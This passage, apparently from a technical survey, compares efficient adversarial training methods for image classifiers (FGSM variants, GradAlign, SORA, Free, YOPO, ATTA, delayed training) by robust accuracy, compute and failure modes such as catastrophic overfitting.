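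The attack used to check robustness can also be too weak. In Pan's experiments, accuracy under a 3-step attack rose to 86% while the network was failing against PGD-10. The only warning Pan found was a drop in the cosine similarity between the directions of the training attack and a PGD attack, from 0.79 to 0.32 over the 200 to 300 batches before the collapse.

*SORA* describes a warning signal that takes less computation, PertAlign, which compares the input gradients at the start and end of the attack step. Training already computes the first gradient for the attack, and it can get the second by extending the weight update's backward pass one layer further, to the pixels. In one run, PertAlign began to fall about 50 batches before a visible gap opened between accuracy under FGSM and accuracy under PGD.

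### Remedies and what they cost

Wong and colleagues thought that random starts help by exposing the network to perturbations throughout the budget, not just at its corners. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this by training on PGD-10 but pushing every final perturbation value to +ε or −ε. Robust accuracy was 50.6%, compared with 50.5% for normal PGD-10, so the network didn't need this variety. They argued instead that a random start followed by clipping makes the perturbation shorter, and the loss is closer to linear over a short distance. With ε = 8/255, the average ℓ2 length matches that of a plain FGSM step of about 7/255. Training with plain FGSM at that step size gave 45.4% robust accuracy, compared with 45.6% with a random start.

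Their own remedy, GradAlign, adds a penalty to the training loss:

$$1 - \cos\Big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y),\; \nabla_x L(\theta, x+\eta, y)\Big)$$

The penalty is zero when the gradient points the same way at the image and at a random nearby point. It prevented catastrophic overfitting on CIFAR-10 with perturbations as large as 32/255. But the penalty contains gradients, so the weight update has to differentiate through a backward pass, and training takes about three times as long as with FGSM alone.

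de Jorge, Bibi and colleagues (2022), in *Make Some Noise*, get similar results for about a third of GradAlign's cost. Their method, N-FGSM, adds random noise of up to 2ε to each value, then takes a full FGSM step from the noisy image and does not clip the result to the budget. Clipping would cancel part of the FGSM step. The method needs no more passes than FGSM.

Catastrophic overfitting does not occur with N-FGSM, even though its perturbations are longer on average than FGSM's and can change an input value by up to 3ε. This casts doubt on the idea that random starts work only by shortening the perturbation. A longer perturbation does not help by itself, since raising the FGSM step size without adding noise left robust accuracy at zero. De Jorge and colleagues suggest that strong noise makes the loss smoother, as GradAlign does, but they leave a full explanation to future work.

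Local linearisation adds Qin and colleagues' local linearity measure, γ, to the training loss. Estimating γ takes a short search, so their method needed about as much compute as PGD training. ELLE, a 2024 method, encourages local linearity with less compute.

*FastAT Benchmark* (Pan and Yao, 2026) compares more than 20 methods using the same networks and training settings. The table shows some of its results at ε = 8/255, with robust accuracy under AutoAttack and training time relative to FGSM. Tiny-ImageNet is a 200-class dataset of 64×64 photographs.

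| Training method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet | Time, CIFAR-10 | Time, Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 37.3% | 16.6% | 14.9% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| N-FGSM | 47.8% | 24.9% | 18.8% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| GradAlign | 48.0% | 25.4% | 17.9% | 2.8 | 4.4 |
| ELLE | 32.5% | 21.2% | 18.8% | 1.5 | 2.4 |
| LIET | 50.0% | 26.6% | 19.9% | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| PGD | 44.3% | 21.4% | 17.0% | 3.5 | 3.5 |
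| PGD with averaged weights | 50.5% | 26.9% | 19.8% | 3.5 | 3.5 |

FGSM training scores above zero because the benchmark keeps the weights from the epoch with the best PGD-10 accuracy on held-out images. On Tiny-ImageNet, GradAlign took longer than the PGD training it was meant to replace. ELLE's average on CIFAR-10 is low, but its three runs varied widely, with a standard deviation of 25 points. Two runs near 47% and one near 3% would give these figures, so one run probably collapsed.

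Pan and Yao conclude that good one-step methods can match or surpass PGD, but how far this holds depends on which PGD row is used for comparison. Averaging the weights over training adds about six points to PGD on CIFAR-10. The benchmark also uses averaging for the one-step methods, so the fair comparison is the last row, which shows PGD with averaging. LIET, a one-step method that tries to remove information about the label from training, comes within half a point of that row on all three datasets and takes 33% to 40% as long.

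Other recent methods come close at this budget. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* describes one that takes 1.02 times as much compute as FGSM and, with a noisy start and an added consistency term, reaches 49.6% on CIFAR-10. Pan's method resets the weights to their moving average whenever PGD-10 accuracy on held-out images drops by more than eight points. It reached 50.45% on CIFAR-10 in about half the time of PGD training. The resets add no compute, but the training itself uses three forward passes per update. With resets, none of four CIFAR-10 runs collapsed, compared with two of four without them. Pan notes that four successes are still compatible with a true failure rate of up to 53%. The resets did not prevent collapse in plain FGSM training, because there the moving average eventually drifts along with the weights.

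### Adapting the step to the curvature

Most of these methods have settings that their developers tuned on CIFAR and similar images. SORA, published in June 2026, instead adjusts the step size as training goes on. It takes the gradient g at the start of the step and g′ at the end, and computes

$$v = \frac{\operatorname{sign}(g)^{T} g'}{\|g\|_1}, \qquad \alpha^* = \min\left(\alpha_{\max},\; \frac{0.02}{1-v}\right)$$

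If the gradient has not changed, v is 1 and the step limit is at its maximum, 2ε. If the loss has stopped rising by the end of the step, v is 0 and the limit falls to 0.02, or about 5 brightness levels. A negative v means the step has passed a peak, and the limit falls further. Each pixel value then gets its own random step between zero and the limit. The method uses a running average of v from earlier batches, so it needs no extra passes and adds almost no computation to FGSM.

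On CIFAR-10, the limit stayed at its maximum for almost the whole run. The limit mattered much more on PathMNIST, a dataset of small human tissue images, where the method kept changing the step size. The results are from AutoAttack with ε = 8/255. ImageNet-100 is a 100-class subset of ImageNet.

| Training method | PathMNIST | ImageNet-100 |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| N-FGSM | 1.9% | 15.5% |
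| SORA | 35.5% | 18.6% |

N-FGSM's failure on PathMNIST shows that a method can prevent catastrophic overfitting on the usual benchmarks but not on other data. *SORA* also reports searching over the older methods' settings and finding none that worked well on PathMNIST without significantly reducing performance on other datasets such as CIFAR-10.

### The gap at larger budgets

Most recent comparisons use ε = 8/255. For larger budgets, the fullest results are those of de Jorge and colleagues, who trained and tested a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at each budget. This is its robust accuracy under AutoAttack:

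| Budget | FGSM | GradAlign | N-FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 79.0% | 79.1% | 79.0% |
| 4/255 | 66.0% | 65.7% | 66.1% |
| 6/255 | 54.0% | 54.0% | 53.9% |
| 8/255 | 0.0% | 44.1% | 44.4% |
| 12/255 | 0.0% | 28.7% | 30.5% |
| 16/255 | 0.0% | 18.4% | 19.0% |

At perturbation budgets up to 6/255, the remedies make no difference. At larger budgets they prevent the collapse, but one-step training still does not match ten-step training. De Jorge and colleagues found that the gap in robust accuracy between one-step training and PGD-10 widened as the budget grew, although clean accuracy was similar. They report that PGD-10 takes ten times as much computation as N-FGSM. Counting the passes for the weight update lowers the ratio to about five.

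Andriushchenko and Flammarion report that FGSM training with a random start and early stopping reached 45.6% accuracy under PGD at a budget of 8/255, compared with 50.5% for PGD-10 training. At 16/255, the figures were 22.2% and 30.7%. The shortfall grew from about a tenth of PGD-10's robust accuracy to more than a quarter. This growth is consistent with curvature being the cause, since the error in the gradient's prediction can grow with the square of the budget.

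A second step does not remove the problem. PGD-2 did well at 8/255, with 48.4% robust accuracy, but both groups found that catastrophic overfitting occurs at larger budgets. Their version uses steps of ε/2, so each step at 16/255 has length 8/255, the same as the single FGSM step that fails at 8/255. Adding GradAlign to PGD-2 prevented the collapse at 16/255.

### Where one step is enough

One-step training is safest with small perturbation budgets. Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that all the methods they tested, from plain FGSM to PGD-10, performed almost equally well up to 6/255 on CIFAR-10 and up to 4/255 on SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers. In their experiments, a random start extended the range for one-step training on CIFAR-10 to 9/255. But in Pan and Yao's benchmark, the results of one-step training with a random start had a standard deviation of more than five points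 at 8/255.

The limit for plain FGSM also depends on the data and the network:

| Dataset and network | FGSM worked at | FGSM collapsed at |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 2/255 to 6/255 | 8/255 and above |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 4/255 to 8/255 | 10/255 and above |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 2/255 and 4/255 | 6/255, in one of two studies |
| ImageNet-100, ResNet-18 | Not tested at smaller budgets | 8/255 |
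| PathMNIST, ResNet-18 | Not tested at smaller budgets | 8/255 |

The two ImageNet studies got opposite results at 6/255. In de Jorge and colleagues' experiment, plain FGSM fell to 0.08% robust accuracy, while FGSM with a random start kept 16.5%. In Andriushchenko and Flammarion's, the random-start version collapsed after three epochs and plain FGSM did not. Andriushchenko and Flammarion lacked the resources to repeat their runs with other random seeds, so chance may explain the difference. At 4/255, the usual perturbation limit for ImageNet, neither method collapsed in either study.

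Longer training can also cause catastrophic overfitting at a perturbation budget where a short run avoids it. When de Jorge and colleagues switched to a longer schedule on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, GradAlign's default penalty no longer prevented it. They had to make the penalty about three times as strong, while N-FGSM needed no change.

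## Ways to make a strong attack cheaper

At larger budgets, one-step training works less well than training on a longer search. Several methods keep the longer search but reduce the computation it needs, mostly by reusing gradients or perturbations that PGD discards. These are slightly out of date because the weights or the pixels have since changed, so the search becomes less accurate.

### One backward pass for two gradients

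In PGD training, the attack's backward passes change only the pixels and the last one changes only the weights. Shafahi and colleagues use every backward pass for both. The pass for a weight update already runs back to the first layer, and extending it to the pixels takes very little extra computation. This gives only one attack step per pass, so they train on the same batch m times in a row. Their "free" adversarial training, or Free-m, works like this:

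1. Load a batch of images x and keep the perturbation δ left over from the previous batch.
2. Run one forward and one backward pass on x + δ to get the gradients for the weights and the pixels.
3. Update the weights.
4. Move every value of δ by the full ε in the direction of its gradient's sign, then clip δ to the budget.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the batch has had m turns, then load the next one.

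Each weight update takes one forward and one backward pass, compared with eight of each for PGD-7. Shafahi and colleagues train on each batch m times in a row and divide the number of epochs by m, so the total number of passes stays close to that of ordinary training. With m = 8, a 200-epoch run becomes 25 epochs.

The resulting search is weaker than PGD with m steps. The weights change after every step, so each gradient comes from a slightly older network. The weights also train on unfinished perturbations. With m = 8, the first update on a batch uses a δ made for other images, the eighth uses one that has had seven steps on the current images, and the average is 3.5 steps.

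Reusing the perturbation δ from the previous batch seems to help only because it gives the attack a nonzero starting point. When Wong and colleagues started FGSM this way, robust accuracy was 42.4%, compared with 44.0% from a random start.

These are the CIFAR-10 results of Shafahi and colleagues for a WideResNet with ε = 8/255:

| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD-20 | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
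| Ordinary | 95.0% | 0.0% | 780 |
| Free, m = 2 | 91.5% | 33.9% | 816 |
| Free, m = 4 | 87.8% | 41.2% | 800 |
| Free, m = 8 | 86.0% | 46.8% | 785 |
| Free, m = 10 | 83.9% | 46.3% | 785 |
| PGD-7 | 87.3% | 45.8% | 5,418 |

On CIFAR-100, Free with m = 8 reached 25.9% accuracy under the same attack, compared with 22.8% for PGD-7, and trained in less than a sixth of the time.

This comparison overstates Free's advantage. It shows Free matching PGD-7 in a seventh of the training time, but the PGD-7 network in the CIFAR-10 table is Mądry and colleagues' original model, which later training schedules improved on. Using the same fast schedule for both methods, Wong and colleagues reached 50.7% robust accuracy with PGD-7 in 68.8 minutes and 46.2% with Free in 20.9 minutes. Clean accuracy was 82.5% for PGD-7 and 78.4% for Free. Free was therefore about three times as fast as PGD-7 but 4.5 points less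 robust, and it did no better than FGSM from a random start.

The gap is similar on ImageNet. At ε = 4/255, a ResNet-50 trained with Free scored 31.8% under PGD-100, while one trained with PGD-2 scored 36.3% but took 3.46 times as long to train. A ResNet-152 trained with Free scored 36.0%. Shafahi and colleagues put its training time at about 2.4 times that of the ResNet-50 trained with Free, or roughly 7,200 minutes, compared with 10,435 minutes for the ResNet-50 trained with PGD-2.

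Free loses accuracy when m is too large. On ImageNet, with perturbations of up to 2/255, robust accuracy peaked at 43.4% with m = 4 and fell to 40.0% with m = 8, while clean accuracy fell from 64.4% to 58.1%. Repeating each batch more times leaves fewer separate visits to each image, and ordinary training also loses accuracy when it repeats batches this way. Researchers still use Free when they need to train a robust network with less compute. For example, *Defense That Attacks* (2025) uses it instead of PGD for all its adversarially trained models.

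### Searching through the first layer

YOPO, short for "You Only Propagate Once", sends most of the attack's updates through the first layer alone. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *You Only Propagate Once*, start from the chain rule. If f₀ is the first layer, the gradient for the perturbation is a product of two factors:

$$\nabla_\delta L = p\cdot\nabla_\delta f_0(x+\delta), \qquad p = \frac{\partial L}{\partial f_0}$$

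The factor p measures how the loss responds to the first layer's output. It depends on every later layer, so computing it takes a full forward and backward pass. The other factor involves only the first layer. YOPO computes p once, holds it fixed for n updates of δ, then recomputes it.

For each batch, YOPO-m-n makes m full passes and m × n passes through the first layer. Each full pass also yields a weight gradient, and the method sums all m gradients for a single weight update. Free-m is nearly the same as YOPO-m-1, except that it updates the weights after every pass.

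The first-layer passes add almost no computation. In a WideResNet-34-10, the first layer does less than 0.01% of the arithmetic because it has only three input channels and 16 output channels. YOPO-5-3 therefore needs the computation of about five full passes per batch, compared with eleven for PGD-10.

The method holds p fixed while δ changes. This approximation is exact only if the later layers keep responding in the same way, and it gets worse as more of their ReLUs switch on or off. If the first layer is a convolution with no ReLU, its own gradient is also constant, so all n updates push each pixel in the same direction and amount to one step n times as long.

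The results suggest that fresh values of p matter more than extra first-layer updates. YOPO-5-3 and YOPO-3-5 both make 15 updates to δ, but their robust accuracy differs by five points:

| Training of a WideResNet-34 on CIFAR-10 | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD-20 | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-3 | 90.1% | 39.2% | 1,134 |
| PGD-5 | 89.7% | 43.9% | 1,574 |
| PGD-10 | 87.3% | 47.0% | 2,713 |
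| Free, m = 8 | 86.3% | 47.0% | 667 |
| YOPO-3-5 | 87.3% | 43.0% | 299 |
| YOPO-5-3 | 86.7% | 48.0% | 476 |

YOPO-5-3 trained 5.7 times as fast as PGD-10, but the faster attack accounts for less than half of that speedup. Zhang and colleagues trained with PGD for 105 epochs, which they describe as common practice, and with YOPO for 40. The shorter run accounts for a factor of 2.6. The remaining factor of 2.2 is the speedup per epoch, and it matches the pass count. YOPO may need fewer epochs because it gets five weight gradients from each batch, but the experiment does not show how well PGD would have done with 40.

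The YOPO experiment with the TRADES loss is a fairer test because both methods ran for 105 epochs. Replacing ten attack steps with YOPO-3-4 cut training time for a ResNet-18 from 633 minutes to 259, a factor of 2.4. Robust accuracy rose from 44.5% to 46.1%. With only two full passes in the search, robust accuracy fell to 42.5%.

On MNIST, YOPO's approximation looks weaker under a longer attack. Zhang and colleagues report that YOPO-5-10 nearly matched PGD-40 training under a 40-step attack, with 96.3% accuracy compared with 96.6%. When Zheng and colleagues reran YOPO, it scored 93.7% under 40 steps and 87.9% under 100. Their PGD-40 network fell only from 96.2% to 94.7%.

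### Carrying perturbations over between epochs

PGD training searches for each image's perturbation from scratch in every epoch. Zheng and colleagues instead store the perturbation and continue from it in the next epoch, a method they call ATTA (adversarial training with transferable adversarial examples). ATTA-1 takes one attack step per image in each epoch, so each weight update needs two forward and two backward passes.

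This works only if a perturbation that fools one version of the network also fools the next. To check, Zheng and colleagues saved the network after each of three successive epochs, attacked each version and tested the perturbations on the version from the next epoch. They compared the number of errors and the size of the loss between the old and new versions, and every ratio was above 0.93. Perturbations made for separately trained networks transferred less well.

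Attack strength built up across epochs. On CIFAR-10, one step per epoch for ten epochs raised the loss as much as a fresh 12-step search. On MNIST, one step per epoch for 40 epochs matched a fresh 35-step search.

Two things can spoil the reuse:

- Developers usually crop and flip each training image at random, so last epoch's perturbation no longer lines up with the picture. ATTA records each crop and flip and reverses it before storing the perturbation. On CIFAR-10, robust accuracy was 51.0% with this correction and 42.6% without it. Leaving out the crops and flips altogether gave 41.6%.
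- The weights change quickly early in training, which makes old perturbations less useful. On CIFAR-10, ATTA discards them all every ten epochs and starts again.

The method stores a perturbation for every training image. For CIFAR-10, including the padding that cropping requires, that is about 240 million values, or one gigabyte at four bytes each. ImageNet has about 1.28 million training images, and at 224×224 their perturbations would take about 770 gigabytes at four bytes per value, or 190 gigabytes at one byte. The perturbations can be stored outside GPU memory, but the training code has to read and write them every epoch.

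On CIFAR-10, training took 134 minutes with ATTA-1 and 2,027 minutes with PGD-10, about 15 times as long. ATTA-10 takes as many steps per batch as PGD-10 but took only 690 minutes. This 2.9-fold difference doesn't come from using fewer attack steps and is probably due mostly to a shorter training run. Going from ten steps to one accounts for the remaining factor of 5.1, which is between the 4.6 and 5.5 calculated from the two ways of counting passes.

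ATTA-1 also scored higher than PGD-10 under the 20-step attack, with 51.0% against 47.1%. Its lead was much smaller under the 100-step attack, PGD-100, with 48.2% against 46.8%. With the TRADES loss, ATTA-1 took about a tenth of the training time but scored lower under PGD-100, with 52.7% against 55.4%.

On ImageNet with a perturbation budget of 2/255, ATTA with two steps per epoch reached 43.5% accuracy under PGD-100, almost the same as Free, though its clean accuracy was nearly four points lower. Training took 97 hours on one consumer GPU, which Zheng and colleagues compare with about 50 hours on four data-centre GPUs for Free.

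### How old a perturbation can be

Reusing old perturbations without refreshing them is much riskier. Bhat, Tsipras and Mądry (2019), in *Towards Efficient Methods for Training Robust Deep Neural Networks*, put attacked MNIST batches in a queue, so the network always trained on examples made for an earlier version of itself. Robust accuracy stayed at about 90% when the examples were up to 32 weight updates old, but fell to around 5% at 64 updates.

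The failing network had learned to resist old perturbations but not new ones. By the time it trained on an attack, it had already developed a different weakness, and the attacks began to cycle. In images from successive points in training, the perturbation looked like a line segment moving across the picture and back. One network with a delay of 64 updates recovered about halfway through a run five times the usual length, but Bhat and colleagues could not establish why.

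With batches of 128 images, an MNIST epoch has about 430 updates, so perturbations carried over from one epoch to the next are far past this limit. ATTA probably avoids the failure because it takes at least one new attack step against the current network before training on each image.

Bhat and colleagues wanted to know how much delay between preparing an attack and training on it is safe, because allowing a delay lets several GPUs work at once. In their system, up to seven GPUs prepare a queue of attacked batches while another updates the weights, without waiting for attacks on the latest version. Eight GPUs made training about five times as fast as one, although the queue doesn't reduce the amount of computation. They also used eight attack steps instead of 40, and together the two changes cut training from four hours to nine minutes.

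Persistent perturbations are also used outside image classifiers. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) trains against one set of adversarial variables that it keeps across batches and updates three times per batch. For evaluation, it reinitializes the variables and takes more steps, because the persistent set might have become stuck at a poor local maximum during training.

### Skipping work inside the network

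Later steps of a PGD search change the image very little, so much of each forward pass repeats the previous one. In *Fine-Grained Iterative Adversarial Attacks with Limited Computation Budget*, Hou, Gao and Liu (2025) found that the activations of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 quickly became very similar from one step to the next, especially if the network had already been adversarially trained.

Hou and colleagues' attack recomputes a layer only when its input has changed by more than a set fraction since the previous step, and otherwise reuses the old output. Reuse alone would stop gradients from passing back through the skipped layers to the pixels, so the method substitutes an approximate gradient for those layers. They report that adversarial training with this attack performs about as well as the usual kind with 30% of the computation. The attack can skip less early in a search, when the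 layers' values are still changing quickly.

Training fewer weights barely speeds up adversarial training. Wang, Ding and Wang (2026), in *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training*, updated about 5% of the weights in a pretrained ViT-B. Peak memory fell from 6.55 to 5.58 gibibytes, but each training step still took 1.11 seconds, against 1.12 when they updated every weight. The attack steps don't need weight gradients, so skipping every weight gradient in the update would only reduce the computation in a PGD-10 training step from the equivalent of 23 forward passes to 22.

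LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices, was slower, at 1.63 seconds per step. Wang and colleagues also found it less robust, with 38.6% accuracy under AutoAttack compared with 41.6% for their own method.

### Training without input gradients

Johnson and Rim drop the search altogether. Their method, published in August 2026, identifies sensitive directions from values that the forward pass already computes. It relies on a way of rewriting a layer of ReLUs:

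$$\operatorname{ReLU}(z) = z - v\,v^{T}z$$

Here z is the list of values entering the ReLUs, and v is a vector of length 1 that points along the negative part of z. Subtracting the component of z along v sets the negative values to zero and leaves the positive ones unchanged, just as the ReLUs do.

Applying this to every layer splits the network into a fixed linear part and a correction that depends on the image. The correction responds to only a few directions in the input, one for each layer of ReLUs. Johnson and Rim call this a low-rank Householder expansion, after a standard kind of reflection in linear algebra.

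Training uses the corresponding directions in the network's output:

- At each ReLU layer, take the correction ReLU(z) − z and pass it through the remaining layers with their ReLUs left out. The result is a list of changes to the class scores.
- Multiply these changes by a random number between −1 and 1 and add them to the network's actual scores.
- Penalise the network if the altered scores no longer favour the class it originally predicted.

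One backward pass then updates the weights, and the method never computes a gradient for the pixels. Johnson and Rim tested it only on MNIST, where their network had seven such directions for 784 input values. The corresponding input directions seem to matter. AutoAttack fooled an undefended network on 28.0% of images, but on only 9.2% after they removed those seven directions from its perturbations, compared with 25.4% after they removed seven random ones.

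An epoch took 12.7 seconds, which is 8.7 times as fast as PGD-40 and equivalent to about 2.8 PGD steps on Johnson and Rim's timing line. They call the gain a "constant-factor trade rather than an asymptotic improvement", because the forward pass lengthens as the network gets deeper. A 50-layer network would have 49 directions, each needing a partial forward pass through half of the network on average. With the backward pass, that would add computation equal to roughly 70 forward passes, compared with 20 for the whole search in PGD-10. Johnson and Rim also describe a way to share work between the partial passes, but they did not use it in their timings.

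The directions describe the network close to the original image, and stop doing so once a perturbation switches many ReLUs. They also ignore the label, so the most sensitive direction need not lead to a wrong class. The table shows accuracy under AutoAttack, with budgets as a share of each image's own ℓ2 length:

| Budget | No defence | Householder expansion | PGD-3 | PGD-40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
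| 2% | 98.6% | 99.0% | 99.0% | 99.0% |
| 7.5% | 88.4% | 94.9% | 96.2% | 96.6% |
| 15% | 17.5% | 60.3% | 72.5% | 76.0% |

Johnson and Rim emphasise that their method matches PGD-3 at budgets up to 2%. But at 2% the undefended network is less than half a point behind, so results in that range are weak evidence of which method defends better. Their model was also the one with the highest validation accuracy out of 25 training runs from different random starting weights.

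### The methods side by side

The next table counts full forward-and-backward passes per weight update. Robust accuracies are comparable only within a group of rows, because the test attacks and training schedules differ between groups. The first CIFAR-10 group comes from Zheng and colleagues, who ran all four methods. The second comes from Wong and colleagues, whose test attack used ten random restarts. None of the CIFAR-10 or ImageNet tests used AutoAttack, so those accuracies are probably a little too high.

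| Method | Passes per update | Extra memory | Test attack | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **CIFAR-10, 8/255** | | | | |
| PGD-10 | 11 | None | PGD-100 | 46.8% |
| Free, m = 8 | 1 | One batch of perturbations | PGD-100 | 47.2% |
| YOPO-5-3 | 5, plus 15 through the first layer | p for one batch | PGD-100 | 47.7% |
| ATTA-1 | 2 | A perturbation for every training image | PGD-100 | 48.2% |
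| **CIFAR-10, 8/255, fast schedule** | | | | |
| PGD-7 | 8 | None | PGD-50, ten restarts | 50.7% |
| Free, m = 8 | 1 | One batch of perturbations | PGD-50, ten restarts | 46.2% |
| **ImageNet, 2/255** | | | | |
| Free, m = 4 | 1 | One batch of perturbations | PGD-100 | 43.4% |
| ATTA-2 | 3 | A perturbation for every training image | PGD-100 | 43.5% |
| **MNIST, 7.5% of ℓ2 length** | | | | |
| PGD-40 | 41 | None | AutoAttack | 96.6% |
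| Householder expansion | 1, with a longer forward pass | Values from the partial passes | AutoAttack | 94.9% |

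## When and where to spend strong attacks

A developer with a fixed amount of compute has to divide it among attack strength, image resolution and the number of images the network trains on. By the K + 1 rule, one training example at 224×224 with PGD-3 takes as much computation as eight at 112×112 with PGD-1, because each smaller image has a quarter of the pixels and needs half as many passes. Developers have mostly saved strong attacks for late in training, and on ImageNet they have cut the number of attack steps to between one and three.

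### Starting with weak attacks or none

At the start of training the weights are random and the network gets nearly every image wrong without any attack, so a long search for a damaging change is wasted. In *Instance adaptive adversarial training*, Balaji, Goldstein and Hoffman (2019) gave each image its own perturbation budget, which shrank whenever an attack on the image succeeded. The budgets collapsed early in training because almost every attack succeeded, so the final method includes a warm-up period with a fixed budget.

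Perturbations made early in training also do little harm to the finished network. In *Improving the affordability of robustness training for DNNs*, Gupta, Dube and Verma trained a WideResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-10 with PGD-10, then attacked versions of the network from earlier epochs and tested the finished network on the perturbed images. It classified images from the early epochs almost as accurately as clean ones. Perturbations became much more harmful at the first drop in the learning rate. The early attacks may still have been useful, since training on them may be why the finished network resists them. Leaving them out of training is a better test of whether they are needed.

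Curriculum adversarial training, which Cai, Liu and Song introduced in 2018, keeps the early attacks but makes them weaker. Gupta and colleagues describe it as increasing the number of PGD steps as training progresses. It was designed to avoid overfitting to strong attacks rather than to save time, but using fewer steps should also make training faster. If the number of steps rose evenly from 0 to 10, training would take about 57% as much computation as using PGD-10 throughout.

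Gupta and colleagues' method, delayed adversarial training, uses no attacks early in training. The network trains on clean images until its loss levels off, then on PGD examples for the rest of the run. To detect when the loss has levelled off, the method compares each epoch's loss with the average over the previous few epochs.

| Dataset and network | Hours, PGD throughout | Hours, delayed | Robust accuracy, PGD throughout | Robust accuracy, delayed |
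|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-10 | 14.7 | 7.8 | 48.5% | 49.7% |
| The same, stopped early | 10.9 | 4.1 | 49.2% | 53.6% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | 6.8 | 3.7 | 41.0% | 41.1% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-50 | 6.9 | 4.0 | 15.2% | 15.2% |
| MNIST, small convolutional network | 2.2 | 1.9 | 91.4% | 91.9% |

The times imply that the WideResNet switched to adversarial training at about epoch 86 of 155. Early stopping ended both runs at around epoch 115, so the delayed network had about 30 epochs of adversarial training, compared with 115 for the other network, and was still more robust. These accuracies were measured with the same PGD settings as in training and would probably be lower under AutoAttack. The time saved also depends on the schedule. When Gupta and colleagues shortened the whole run, delaying the attacks cut the time from 9.5 hours to 6.8, or 28%.

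Gupta and colleagues found that switching to adversarial training too late lowered both clean and robust accuracy, and they concluded that a fully trained ordinary network is a bad starting point. But their late runs switched after the learning rate had dropped, when the weights could no longer change much. Singh, Croce and Hein (*Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, 2023) started with classifiers that had finished ordinary training and gave them a new learning-rate schedule. After 50 epochs of adversarial training, these networks had 4.5 to 9.9 points more robust accuracy than networks that had started from random weights. Developers can often download a trained classifier, so delaying the attacks this way takes little extra compute.

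Another kind of curriculum raises the perturbation budget ε instead of the number of attack steps. Debenedetti, Sehwag and Mittal (2022), in *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers*, increased ε evenly from zero over the first epochs. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, a 20-epoch warm-up raised a small transformer's robust accuracy from 30.5% to 34.9%. On the full dataset, a 10-epoch warm-up raised a larger network's robust accuracy by only 0.7 points. The warm-up saves no computation, because the attack takes the same number of steps at every ε.

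### Attacking only some of the images

A developer can also attack throughout training but leave most images unperturbed. *Scaling Adversarial Training via Data Selection* (Ye, Wang and Bhandare, December 2025) describes a method that attacks a quarter of each batch with PGD-10. It picks images at random but favours those with a small margin, which is the gap between the network's score for the correct class and its highest score for any other class. These images lie close to a boundary between classes, so a small change is more likely to push them across it. A second version favours images whose weight gradients point in nearly the same direction as the average gradient for the batch.

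The results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 were:

| Images attacked during training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD-40 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89.27% | 11.55% |
| All | 78.73% | 38.02% |
| A random quarter | 71.28% | 30.23% |
| A quarter, favouring small margins | 79.32% | 40.25% |
| A quarter, favouring typical gradients | 73.48% | 32.19% |

Ye and colleagues describe the saving as "up to 50%", a threefold reduction in attack computation and a nearly twofold reduction in training time. Their measured training time on CIFAR-10 fell by 22%, from 255.62 minutes to 198.53. Based on the number of passes, the reduction should be much larger, since the attack's average computation per image falls from 20 forward passes to 5, and the total, including the weight update, falls from 23 to about 9. Choosing the images takes some time, and a GPU may run inefficiently on a quarter of a batch, which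 could explain the gap, but the paper does not break down the timing.

The accuracies also need checking. The undefended network scored 11.55% under PGD, which suggests that the test attack was weak, since such a network normally scores close to zero at this budget. Attacking a random quarter of the images gave a clean accuracy seven points lower than attacking all of them, although attacking fewer should make clean accuracy easier to keep. The experiments cover only MNIST and CIFAR-10, so they don't show whether the method works on large images or large networks, where the saving in computation would matter most.

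### The first large runs on ImageNet

*Adversarial Logit Pairing* (Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow, 2018) was the first paper to train an ImageNet classifier on PGD examples. Training took about six days on 53 machines, each with one P100 GPU. Initially, the machines updated the weights without waiting for one another, but this made the gradients out of date and training converged poorly. PGD training alone reached only 3.9% accuracy under the strongest attack tried, with perturbation budgets of up to 16/255.

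A year later, Balaji and colleagues used 30 attack steps and up to 128 GPUs. Their training times are for a method that runs one or two extra 10-step attacks per image to set each image's perturbation budget, so plain PGD-30 should take less time. For comparison, they trained a ResNet-50 with plain PGD-30. It scored 35.8% at 16/255 under a 1,000-step attack towards randomly chosen wrong classes, although its clean accuracy was only 51.0%.

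| Work | Network | Training steps | Budget | Hardware and time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kannan and colleagues, 2018 | Inception v3 | Several | Up to 16/255 | 53 GPUs, about 6 days |
| Balaji and colleagues, 2019 | ResNet-50 | 30 | 16/255 during warm-up, then set per image | 64 GPUs, 92 hours |
| Balaji and colleagues, 2019 | ResNet-101 | 30 | 16/255 during warm-up, then set per image | 128 GPUs, 78 hours |
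| Balaji and colleagues, 2019 | ResNet-152 | 30 | 16/255 during warm-up, then set per image | 128 GPUs, 94 hours |
| Debenedetti and colleagues, 2022 | XCiT-S12 | 1 | 4/255 | 64 TPU cores, 19.5 hours |
| Singh and colleagues, 2023 | Several | Mostly 2 | 4/255 | About 20,000 GPU-hours for the whole project |

As the number of attack steps fell from 30 to one or two, the task also became easier because the budget shrank from 16/255 to 4/255. Balaji and colleagues moved each value by one brightness level per step, so an attack needed at least 16 steps to get from the original image to the edge of the 16/255 budget. At 4/255, a single step of 4 levels reaches the edge. The loss also curves less over the smaller range, and one-step training had already avoided catastrophic overfitting on ImageNet at that budget. The later results therefore don't show that one or two steps would have been enough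 at 16/255.

### What another step adds

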